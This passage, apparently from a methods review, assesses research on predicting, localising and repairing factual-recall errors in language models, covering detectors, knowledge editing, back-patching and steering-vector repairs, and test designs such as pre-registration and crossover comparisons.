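*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study of error prediction, has this difficulty. It examined how strongly the final position attends to the subject of a question in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Across more than 40,000 prompts in ten datasets, the models attended more to the subject when they answered correctly, which fits the standard account of extraction.

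They then trained a logistic regression on the attention weights of every head in every layer to predict whether the answer was right. The results below are AUROCs on held-out questions for the 70-billion-parameter model. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and popularity is the number of site links on the subject's Wikidata page. They had popularity data for only some datasets.

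| Question | Attention | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Founding year of a football team | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Director of a film | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Performer of a song | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Mother tongue of a person | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |
| Citizenship of a person | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |

Attention predicted errors better than popularity did, but for football teams the difference was only 0.01. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also showed that attention weights predict a basketball player's popularity (a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models). Low attention may therefore cause errors, or it may simply result from the model having rarely seen the name. The film result suggests that attention contains information that site links don't. However, site links are only a rough proxy for how often the training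 data mention a subject, and attention might be a better one.

The errors were also of different kinds. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the right birth year for only 18% of the players, and many of the rest were probably facts it had never stored. On mother tongues, where attention did best, the success rate was 48%, 46% and 46% at the three model sizes. The lack of improvement over a tenfold increase in size is odd, and since the study graded answers by exact match, some answers marked wrong may differ from the correct ones only in format.

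Yuksekgonul and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the detector was always trained on other questions about the relation it was tested on. This was also true when they trained one detector on a mixture of relations. For the largest model, that detector's AUROC on football teams fell to 0.71, below the popularity baseline. They left to future work the test of whether changing the attention changes the model's answers. The study therefore provides a good detector and a plausible hypothesis about what causes the errors.

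### Setting up a fair test

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the claim about capitals holds up on new questions.

1. Freeze everything that could be adjusted later: the head, the token position, the threshold for "too weak", the choice of comparison runs and the grading rule.
2. Draw new questions about subjects that played no part in the diagnosis, and apply the storage check so that only facts the model has stored remain. If the claim is meant to cover more than countries, include a new relation, such as the capitals of US states and Canadian provinces, many of which are not the largest city.
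3. Measure head B on each question and write down the predicted errors, the predicted wrong answers and the predicted effect of restoring the head. Deposit the file somewhere public with a date on it before reading any of the model's answers.
4. Train the cheap predictors on the same original errors, and let each flag as many questions as the diagnosis does.
5. Collect the answers, run the interventions, and score every prediction once.

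The test questions should be about new subjects, because a reworded question about Australia can fail for most of the same reasons as the original. New relations are a harder test, because a detector can learn that one relation is difficult, or that a certain wrong answer is common in it, and neither helps it predict errors on other relations. A diagnosis limited to one relation can't fairly be faulted for failing on another, but researchers should state that limit before testing.

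Three predictors that take little computation are worth including. Output confidence requires no extra computation and reflects everything the model has computed. Including subject popularity checks for the most likely correlate. A probe on all the activations measures how much information about errors is available anywhere in the network. If this probe does much better than the blamed components, they capture only part of what distinguishes the failing runs. If probes on random heads do as well as a probe on head B, the signal is not specific to head B.

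A good diagnosis could predict errors that a model's confidence fails to predict. Models can learn misleading associations, such as one between a surname and a nationality, and *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that these produce confident errors that standard detection methods miss. A diagnosis that explains why the model prefers the wrong answer should still predict such errors. Reporting results separately for confident errors would show whether it does.

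### What ten extra errors are worth

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 new test questions wrong. The diagnosis flags 150 questions, and 90 of them are errors. Its precision, the share of flagged questions that are errors, is 60%, and its recall, the share of errors it flags, is 45%. Flagging 150 questions at random would catch about 30 errors. Flagging the 150 questions with the least popular subjects would catch 80, only ten fewer than the diagnosis, for a precision of 53% and a recall of 40%.

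Whether the diagnosis's lead of ten errors is more than luck depends on how many errors both predictors caught. If the diagnosis caught all 80 of the errors that popularity caught and ten more, the split is 10 to 0, and two equally good predictors would produce one that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. If they had 70 errors in common, the diagnosis caught 20 that popularity missed and popularity caught 10 that the diagnosis missed. Two equally good predictors would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time, so it would be worth testing more questions.

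The total also hides the more useful comparison, which is between questions of similar popularity. Suppose the 70 shared errors came from 100 questions that both predictors flagged:

| Flagged by | Questions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Popularity only | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Diagnosis only | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Neither | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |

Among the rare subjects, the model gets 70% of the questions flagged by the diagnosis wrong, compared with 20% of the rest. Among the other subjects, the rates are 40% and 12.5%. The diagnosis therefore adds considerable predictive information to this crude measure of popularity, even though its lead was only ten errors.

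The ten errors are much weaker evidence about the cause. Head B's output might be a finer measure of rarity than page views, and that alone could produce the same table. The predicted wrong answers help only if they are more accurate than those from a simple rule, such as always naming the largest city. The predicted cure is harder to explain away. If restoring head B corrects 60 of the 90 flagged errors but only 11 of the 110 that the diagnosis missed, popularity gives no reason to expect that difference.

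The wrong predictions also need explaining. In the 60 false alarms, head B was weak but the model still answered correctly. Unless other heads compensated, this is evidence against the claim that a weak head B is sufficient to cause the error. The 110 missed errors must have some other cause, so a diagnosis meant to explain all errors about capitals has failed on more than half of them.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. The detector wrongly flagged 7.5% of the correctly answered questions. If that rate and the recall stayed the same but the model answered only 5% of questions incorrectly, precision would drop from 60% to about 24%. AUROC doesn't change with the error rate, so it can be very high even for a detector whose alarms would mostly be false in use.

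### Predicting errors from a mechanism found in correct answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, came closer to testing an account. They asked whether they could use a mechanism found in correct answers to predict when a model will be wrong under new conditions. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and one of their five tasks was factual recall. The prompt gives a city and its country, then a second city, and the model must name the second city's country. The questions cover 3,125 cities in 158 countries.

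Using distributed alignment search on pairs of correctly answered prompts, they found the part of the activation at the city's last token, around layers 13 and 14, that determines which country the model names. Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, then checks each new prompt in three steps:

1. Run the prompt, and save the model's answer and the part of the activation that should carry the country.
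2. Insert that part into runs on several other cities that the model answered correctly, leaving the rest of each run alone.
3. Count how often those runs now produce the answer from the new prompt.

If they usually do, the new answer came through the normal mechanism, and the method predicts that it is correct. Otherwise, the answer depended on something else in the prompt, and the method predicts an error.

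Huang and colleagues changed the conditions by translating the template, or by giving two example cities from a single country, such as Suriname, before asking about a city elsewhere. With the Suriname examples, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The questions still asked for the countries of cities in the same collection, so many of the added errors are probably recall failures. The table gives each predictor's AUROC, and for confidence it gives the best of several versions.

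| Predictor | Original format | Translated | Suriname examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the country activations | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

They repeated the test with examples from seven countries. As accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnamese cities to 72% with Surinamese ones, the best AUROC for confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while the AUROC for simulation stayed at about 0.93. Across all five tasks, simulation was the best method in eight of ten changed settings.

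This is good evidence that the location matters, because the researchers found it by studying correct answers and it remained informative under conditions they had not used to find it. Most of the gain seems to come from the location rather than the simulation, since an ordinary probe on the same activations did nearly as well. However, the errors were not entirely unseen, because Huang and colleagues chose settings such as the layer using a validation set in the original format, half of which were wrong answers.

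The method predicts only whether an answer is wrong. It needs the model's answer as an input, so it can't predict what the wrong answer will be. The study doesn't use it to propose a fix. The relation was also the same throughout. Like Yuksekgonul and colleagues, Huang and colleagues mention no predictions registered in advance.

The method's logic implies that it should catch errors in which something in the prompt overrides a correctly retrieved country, but miss errors in which retrieval itself failed. If the model retrieves the wrong country at the city's last token and then processes it normally, inserting that activation elsewhere will reproduce the wrong country, and the method will rate the answer as correct. Sorting the missed errors into these two types would test this account and take little work.

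Parts of the activation that had more control over the answer were usually better at predicting errors, but some early layers had strong causal effects and predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early representations easily whether or not its final answer is right. A component can therefore be essential to correct recall without being the cause when recall fails. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, researchers knew little about the mechanism beyond how the model selects an option, and in the original format simulation did slightly worse than confidence (0.79 against 0.81).

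### A score that needs the right answer

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe their score as strongly predictive of errors, but it works differently. At each layer they apply the logit lens to the position that produces the answer and keep the highest-scoring words. They sort these words into those that fit the intended meaning of the prompt and those that fit a competing one. The score is

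alignment score = alignment with fitting words / alignment with all the words kept

where a word's alignment is the absolute cosine similarity between its output vector and the activation. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B reads about a bank beside a river. The words kept at layer 15 concern rivers, but by layers 23 and 27 they concern money, and the model answers as if the bank were a financial one.

Across 750 examples per model, in four models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters, the score at the last layer had a correlation of −0.86 with the error rate. A strong correlation is expected, because a last-layer activation that points towards words for the wrong meaning is already close to being the wrong answer. Computing the score also requires knowing which meaning is intended, so it can't flag a new question whose answer is unknown.

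The layer-by-layer traces might still support a prediction. If the score at layer 15, with a threshold fixed beforehand, forecast the final answer on new prompts better than the model's own leading candidate at that layer, that would show that the drift begins there. But most of the examples concern the meaning of words in context, so even that result would apply only indirectly to recall failures. One exception is a prompt describing the little-known entrepreneur Elon Ganor, which the model completed with "Elon Musk". Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to associations with the more famous name. Their explanation predicts similar errors for other obscure people who share a first name and an occupation with a celebrity, which anyone could check.

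### Predicting which wrong answer will appear

The idea that a frequent association can crowd out a rarer but correct one appears in several accounts, among them Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. It is attractive for prediction because it implies a specific wrong answer. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, developed a method that finds the words in a prompt responsible for a given false answer. For each fragment of the prompt, which need not be continuous, they estimate

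Ψ = log [ P(false answer, given the fragment) / P(false answer) ]

If a false name appears in 2% of all outputs but in 40% of those from prompts that contain a certain fragment, the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3. These probabilities are estimated from 512 variants of the prompt, made by swapping tokens for similar ones. The fragment is then built one token at a time, and the 20 best candidates are kept at each step.

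The search starts from a false answer the model has already given, so it can't predict which questions will fail. But Sun and colleagues then test the fragment in contexts that played no part in the search. They surround it with random tokens, or with text written by other language models, and count how often the same false answer returns. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarise a paper from its link and instead described the famous paper that introduced the Adam optimiser. Parts of the link still produced the Adam paper's title when the rest of the prompt was gibberish.

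When given fragments half as long as the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the false answer in 46.5% of cases, compared with 19.8% for fragments chosen by the next best method. For Olmo-7B, the figures were 42.5% and 27.5%. The comparison with other methods is essential because some false answers are easy to produce by accident. On one set of numerical questions, the Llama model repeated the false answer 87% of the time, but it also did so 58% of the time with fragments from a competing method. For biographies, the rates were 29% and 5%. The biography result is better evidence despite the lower rate, because the competing method's fragments rarely produced the false answer.

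Sun and colleagues predict the wrong answer in a new context, which neither Huang nor Yuksekgonul and colleagues attempt. However, they explain the error by the input and do not identify a faulty component. In Olmo-7B, whose training data are public, the rate at which a fragment reproduced the false answer had a correlation of 0.72 with how often training documents containing the fragment also contained that answer. This suggests that a researcher could make a full forecast by finding fragments tied to the wrong entity in the training data, writing questions that contain them, and recording the expected false answers before running the model.

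Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the theory that a prompt activates two competing paths, one to the right answer and one to a shortcut, and that the model favours whichever was more frequent in training. Under their assumptions, the shortcut answer is at least as probable as the right one whenever the shortcut is sufficiently more frequent. They test this with 2,925 questions that describe two similar scientists and then add a fact that rules one of them out. They use separate questions to check whether the model has learned the relevant facts.

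Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting, often despite answering the separate questions correctly. These errors resemble recall failures, since the model had the knowledge but did not use it. But with two candidates there is only one possible wrong answer, so predicting it is trivial. The theory would gain support if models made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more frequent one than when the right candidate was.

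Read strictly, the theory implies that models should fail on most questions where the wrong scientist is much more frequent, which is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 2.5%. Hu and colleagues explain that a model can avoid the shortcut if the two candidates appeared together in its training data and it learned to tell them apart. That may well be true, but unless someone measures beforehand how often each pair occurs together, the same explanation can be given for any question the model gets right.

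## Using repair as evidence

A successful repair supports a diagnosis if the repair would probably have failed had the diagnosis been wrong. Correcting the error is not enough, because many different changes to a network can produce the same answer. Suppose a model names the wrong capital of Australia, and a researcher adds a vector to the last layer that raises the logit of "Canberra" by 10. The model now gives the right answer, whatever caused the original error, so the repair shows only that the output can be changed.

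### Editing facts where they are not stored

Researchers used to overlook this distinction. To confirm that a component stored a fact, they often edited the component and checked whether the answer changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) changed this by comparing the two kinds of evidence fact by fact.

The main editing method they tested was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced together with causal tracing. ROME changes one fact by altering one MLP layer. It treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps a vector k, which represents the subject, to a vector v. An optimiser searches for a new v that makes the model give the desired answer. ROME then replaces W with W + abᵀ, choosing the vectors a and b so that the new matrix maps k to the new v.

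If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing should work best there. To test this, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model from 2021, completed correctly. For each fact they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. They then edited the fact to a false one at each of nine layers and scored the result:

rewrite score = [P(false answer, after) − P(false answer, before)] / [1 − P(false answer, before)]

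An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

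The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to produce the right answer while noise hid the subject, which is the situation causal tracing creates. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a localisation method that zeroes activations.

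### Replies and later work

Hase and colleagues argued that causal tracing measures which activations carry information about the answer during a run, while editing concerns which weights are best to change. Because of this difference, their result means that a successful edit adds little support to a claim about where the fact is, but it does not make the traces wrong.

A second reply is that these experiments included no recall failures to repair. The model already recalled all 652 facts correctly, and the main edits replaced right answers with wrong ones. Repairing a recall failure means restoring the step that failed, not writing in a new answer. The task closest to repair was raising the probability of a correct answer, but the model was already giving that answer. The study therefore leaves open whether repairing a failed step works best at the faulty component.

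The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described may explain why edits succeed in layers that do not store the fact. They found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble interventions along a single direction. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the interventions' rewrite scores fell below 0.001.

Causal tracing can also give inconsistent results for a single fact. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. One example is weak evidence, but averages over many facts can hide such variation. An average map can point to a sensible region for editing even if the map for a particular fact doesn't predict how well that fact will edit.

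If an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, perhaps it can succeed almost anywhere in the model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. An earlier method had picked the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a direction to each head's activations. At first the choice of heads seemed to matter a lot, because the same method did much worse on random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

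Wang and Veitch then used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to training the whole model. Editing a single head matched training the whole model for 5 of 24 heads picked at random, and none of the 5 had been good at separating true from false. The first comparison had probably favoured the chosen heads because the method computed its directions from the same activations it had used to pick them. Truthfulness is a broader behaviour than recalling a capital, but the problem is general because, given enough right answers, an optimiser can produce a behaviour by changing any of many different parts of a network.

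The choice of site can still matter if the test is hard enough. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited which sport an athlete plays in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They compared edits to the MLP layers that carry out enrichment, to sites selected by causal tracing, and to random sites, training the same number of parameters in each case. On multiple-choice versions of the edited questions, edits to the enrichment layers beat the others by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. When they retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, up to 63% of the erased information came back after edits to the traced sites, compared with about 20% after edits to the enrichment layers.

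When the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf, however, most sites did about equally well. These edits also replaced true facts with false ones, so they too repaired no failure. Guo and colleagues add the possibility that the advantage of editing the right site shows only in how far the edit carries over to other prompts, not in whether it works on the prompt it was made for.

### What a diagnostic repair must show

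A repair can succeed even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong. Five conditions rule out the most likely ways this can happen. The example is head B from the first toy model, whose contribution to "Canberra" falls from 5 to 1 when the model errs.

The repair should restore the faulty step without supplying the answer. Patching in head B's output from a correct run about Australia is a fair test of necessity, but that output carries "Canberra" with it, and delivering the answer there might help even if the fault were elsewhere. Multiplying the head's own weak output by 5 only makes it stronger. If the same multiplication produces "Canberra" for Australia and "Ankara" for Turkey, the two answers must have come from the model. Fine-tuning, which Yu and colleagues used as the repair, is harder to judge on this point because the training examples may teach the model something it lacked.

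The repair should also work better at the blamed site than at other sites when the size of the change, the number of trained parameters and the amount of tuning are the same. If a researcher tries 50 combinations of layer and strength at head B, the blamed site, but one standard setting at every other head, the repair will probably work best at head B even if that head has no special role. Wang and Veitch's results suggest tuning the repair separately at each comparison site, even though this multiplies the work.

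A larger measured fault should need a stronger repair. If head B contributes b to "Canberra" and the rest of the toy model is unchanged, the error margin is 2 − b, and multiplying the head's output by k makes it 2 − kb. With b = 1, the error disappears once k exceeds 2. With b = 0.5, k must exceed 4, and with b = 0, no multiplication helps. The researcher can measure b on each failing question, record the k it should need, and then try several values. If a repair works equally well whether head B was weak or normal, it is not working by correcting the head's weakness.

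The same repair, with its settings frozen, should correct held-out errors of the same kind, including errors on reworded prompts. A repair tuned on "The capital of Australia is" might work only on that sentence. It should also work on "Australia's seat of government is the city of" and "The capital of Turkey is".

Finally, the repair should leave other behaviour intact. Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and 500 of its errors fit the diagnosis. A repair that fixes 60% of those errors corrects 300 answers, but if it also makes 5% of the originally correct answers wrong, it introduces 400 new errors. Such damage is also evidence about the diagnosis, because a repair that changes many answers may be fixing errors simply by disturbing the model's answers in general. Making a model decline to answer whenever a classifier flags a likely error prevents the wrong answer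 but does not recover the right one, so it is not a repair in this sense.

### The crossover test

Comparing two rival diagnoses allows a stronger test than examining either alone. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher has 200 held-out errors. In 100 of them, enrichment has failed, so the subject's vector lacks the requested attribute. In the other 100, the vector contains the attribute but extraction has failed. Repair 1 strengthens the MLP outputs at the subject, repair 2 strengthens the extracting heads, and repair 3 applies a general steering vector.

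| Repair | Enrichment errors cured (of 100) | Extraction errors cured (of 100) | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair 1 | 55 | 12 | 67 |
| Repair 2 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Repair 3 | 45 | 44 | 89 |

Repair 1 alone could mean that extraction errors are just harder to cure, for example because the wrong answer leads by a larger margin. Repair 2 rules this out, because it cures extraction errors five times as often as enrichment errors. Repair 1 likewise rules out the possibility that enrichment errors are harder to cure. Neuropsychologists call the equivalent pattern in brain damage a double dissociation. Damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a second region does the opposite. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide to judging claims about circuits, traces the logic to a 1988 book by Shallice and criticizes most studies of language models for testing only half of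 the pattern.

The crossover is (55 − 12) + (50 − 10) = 83 percentage points. With 100 errors in each class, its standard error is roughly 8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The two classes differ by one point for repair 3.

Repair 3 corrects the most errors, so a company that wants fewer wrong answers should choose it. But its success is not evidence that there are two kinds of error, or that either diagnosis is right. The repair may make the model treat the prompt more clearly as a question of fact, which could help whichever step was weak.

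The researcher must use measurements of the model's internal state to sort the errors before running any repair, because defining enrichment errors as those that repair 1 cures would guarantee the result. Repair 1 leaves 45 enrichment errors in place, and trying it at greater strength would show whether it was too weak or whether those errors have another cause. A crossover alone doesn't establish localisation. A repair two layers away might cure the same 55 and 12 errors, so the researcher must still compare repairs at other sites.

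### Back-patching for two-step questions

Published repairs meet some of these conditions and miss others. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), an influential early case, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to retrieve John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. It tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 202 to 595 errors for each. For every error, the model answered both steps correctly when asked separately, so it had stored both facts.

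They tested when each name appeared by copying activations into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what they represent. "John Lennon" usually became readable in the early layers, and the final answer in later ones. From this they proposed that the model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about his spouse.

In the repair, called *back-patching*, the researcher runs the prompt, takes the vector from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there. The information then passes through the layers in between a second time. Because the vector comes from the same run rather than a correct one, it contains the answer only if the model had already computed it.

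Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position. In Llama 3 8B it corrected 39% when applied at the end of the first step and 47% at the end of the prompt. These rates are upper bounds, because Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 496 outputs to believe. They say that back-patching is not yet practical and that letting the model reason in writing would work far better. They also report that back-patching kept 100% of the correct answers, but they counted an answer as kept if any one pair of layers left it correct.

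A fairer test would choose one pair of layers using half of the errors and apply it to the other half. The researcher could also try 496 arbitrary disturbances of similar size on each error and measure how often at least one produces the right answer.

The evidence that the first step finishes too late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, intermediate answers such as Lennon first became readable at layer 11.9 on average in failing runs and at layer 8.9 in correct ones. But in two of the six models, they appeared slightly earlier in failing runs. If lateness causes the failures, back-patching should most often fix the questions whose intermediate answers appear latest, which would be easy to check.

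The same repair also fits another explanation. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain it as making up for weak recall in the early layers. They used questions with up to four steps and found that the steps need not finish in order. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject (layer 5.6). A strictly sequential process could not produce this order. They saw no such reversal on two-step questions, so Biran and colleagues' account may still hold for the questions it was based on.

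Back-patching can't show whether the first step was late or weak, since a second pass through the early layers should help in either case. It might help to compare how often back-patching corrects the model's answer on questions where the intermediate answer appeared late but clearly and on questions where it appeared early but faintly.

### Repairing recall in other languages

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, came closer to a crossover test. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered 21.3% correctly. Using the logit lens, they found that the English answer tended to lead in the middle layers before the answer in the prompt's language replaced it near the end. They inferred that the model retrieves the fact through the mechanism it uses for English and then converts the answer into the prompt's language.

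This suggests that the fault can occur in two places. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21 but the final answer was still wrong, so conversion had failed. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer did not rank first, which Lu and colleagues attribute to weak use of the English recall mechanism. Some of these errors probably involve facts the model never stored, because it answered only 61% of the test questions correctly in English.

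The division also depends heavily on the layer. By the paper's counts, the share of errors with a correct English answer is 12% at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. In 24% of the questions the model got right, the English answer was not leading at layer 21, so either the model can reach answers without going through English or the logit lens misses some cases where it does.

They built one repair for each fault:

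- The translation vector is the mean activation on prompts that ask for a translation, minus the mean on factual questions. They added it at layer 21.
- The recall vector is the mean activation on factual questions that follow five worked examples. They injected it at layer 3, at twice its normal strength.

Each is a single vector used for all ten relations and all five languages, so neither can contain the answer to a particular question. The table shows results on test questions, averaged over the five languages. Conversion is the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers.

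| Repair | Correct English answer inside the model | Conversion | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 39.6% | 20.1% |
| Translation vector | 33.5% | 67.7% | 31.5% |
| Recall vector | 51.6% | 61.1% | 39.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 61.3% | 41.2% |

The translation vector behaves as the diagnosis predicts. It raises conversion by 28 points and hardly affects the earlier stage. The recall vector raises the earlier stage by 22 points, but it also raises conversion by 21, so only the translation vector acts mainly on the stage it was designed to repair. Part of the recall vector's effect on conversion could come from selection, because the vector changes which questions have a correct English answer, and the new ones may be easier to convert. Following the same questions through both conditions would settle this.

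The recall vector also raised accuracy on English prompts, from 61% to 72%, which casts further doubt on it. If the fault were that prompts in other languages fail to engage the English mechanism, the repair should do little for English prompts. The recall vector may be closer to the general steering vector in the invented example, which makes the model recognise a request for a fact in any language. The translation vector lowered English accuracy slightly, to 59%.

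Evidence from inside the model is more favourable. Lu and colleagues identified the five attention heads that mattered most for each relation in English. When the model failed in another language, ablating these heads made almost no difference. After they injected the recall vector, the same ablation lowered performance considerably, so the repaired answers depend on the heads diagnosed as idle. Back-patching lacks this kind of check, although even this check can't show that the idle heads caused the original failure.

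The repair's largest gain was in Chinese, from 2.4% to 41.8%. It also worked on relations that were not used to build the vectors, where it clearly beat a baseline that translated the question into English and the answer back. Fine-tuning reached higher accuracy overall, and putting five worked examples in the prompt also did better than the repair. All of these results come from one small model, so larger models may not fail in the same two places.

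### Diagnosis and repair in 2026

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give a clear example of a repair derived from a diagnosis, though they repaired an editing method, not recall. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. Edits worked when the new answer was one token long but got much worse as answers grew longer. Park and Jo found that the method optimised each edit with the whole answer blank, whereas the answer is partly filled in during later generation steps. Including these partly filled states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance. The diagnosis also implies that the correction should make no difference for one-token answers, which are never partly filled in.

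*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which examined why models fail to combine skills, reports more discouraging results. Transplanting a working internal state restored the missing behaviour in 19 of 30 cases, while a search for a shared faulty site succeeded in 7 of 39, on a different measure. The paper treats the restorations as evidence of what the intervention can do, not of how the failures arose.

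*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human supervisors' corrections to AI agents to locate the faulty computations, and recorded its predictions before each experiment. It found one success that replicated. But none of the low-compute measurements it tried could predict whether editing the located parts would beat training the model to imitate the corrections, and two rules for predicting this proved false.

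## The diagnosis of failed enrichment and failed extraction

Few studies of factual errors have offered both a causal account and a repair derived from it. *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, and it bases its account on the two stages of recall. Errors come from *failed enrichment* when lower MLP layers supply too little information about the subject, and from *failed extraction* when the information is there but the upper layers select the wrong attribute. In a revised version later that year, Yu and colleagues changed the rule for sorting errors and added the repair. They had first attributed failed extraction to attention heads and MLPs in the upper layers, but in the published abstract they name only the attention heads. All the models they studied date from 2023 or earlier.

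### Sorting the errors

The revised study tested Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on about 80,000 queries, such as "Toulouse is the twin city of", from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several wordings for each relation. For each wrong answer, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs and checked how highly the right answer ranked. If it never entered the top 1% of the vocabulary, they counted the error as failed enrichment, and otherwise as failed extraction. By this rule, 22.1% of Llama-2's errors were failed enrichment and 77.9% were failed extraction. In GPT-J the shares were 67.3% and 32.7%.

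These shares depend on the cut-off. A stricter cut-off can only move errors from extraction to enrichment, and a looser one can only do the reverse. The top 1% ends at rank 320 in Llama-2's vocabulary and at rank 502 in the larger vocabularies of the other models, so an error where the right answer's best rank is 400 counts as failed enrichment in Llama-2 but as failed extraction in GPT-J.

The right answer also has many chances to meet the rule. If its ranks in 32 layers were random and independent, it would have a 28% chance of entering the top 1% at least once. Real ranks aren't random, but Chughtai and colleagues found that MLP layers promote the whole class of possible answers, so "Atlanta" may rank highly whenever the question asks for a city. An error can then count as failed extraction although the model retrieved nothing about Toulouse. But the logit lens is least reliable in the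 lower layers, where enrichment happens, and may miss an attribute that is present. Reporting the shares at several cut-offs would show how much the difference between Llama-2 and GPT-J depends on the cut-off.

The rule also doesn't check whether the model has stored the fact. In examples from the first version, GPT-2 XL completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" and "Asprey's headquarters are in" with "New". "April" is a reasonable continuation of an ambiguous prompt, and the model may have stored nothing about Asprey. Unstored facts will mostly be classed as failed enrichment, so that class could mean something quite different in a current model such as GPT-5.2, where Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of errors to recall failures.

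The different wordings in ParaRel allow an easy check. When a prompt begins with "Toulouse", the vectors at "Toulouse" are the same whatever follows. Suppose the model fails on "Toulouse is the twin city of" but succeeds on "Toulouse has as its twin city". Enrichment at the subject was identical in the two runs, so it can't explain why only one failed. If many errors in the failed-enrichment class disappear under such a rewording, the class includes many errors that are not failures of enrichment.

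### What the patching tests

The causal evidence comes from a variant of causal tracing with three runs:

1. In the failing run, the researchers save every activation and compute y = log(P(wrong answer) / P(right answer)), which equals the error margin.
2. In the noised run, they add random noise to the subject's token vectors and keep only noise that lowers the margin, to y′.
3. In the patched run, they repeat the noised run but set one activation to its value from the failing run. The margin is now y″.

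This procedure puts a faulty state into a better run, so it tests sufficiency. The first version uses the natural measure, y″ − y′, which is the part of the error that the faulty state brings back. The revised version uses y″ − y instead and describes the result as the effect of overwriting a failing state with a good one, which would test necessity.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. According to the appendix, the noise lowered the margin from 11.7 to 2.3 on average. An activation that had no effect would leave the margin at 2.3. Then y″ − y′ would be 0, as it should be, but y″ − y would be −9.4, which looks like a large cure. Yu and colleagues most likely tested sufficiency and made a slip in the revised formula, since the steps describe that test and the first version's appendix also subtracts y′. Their code would show which formula they used.

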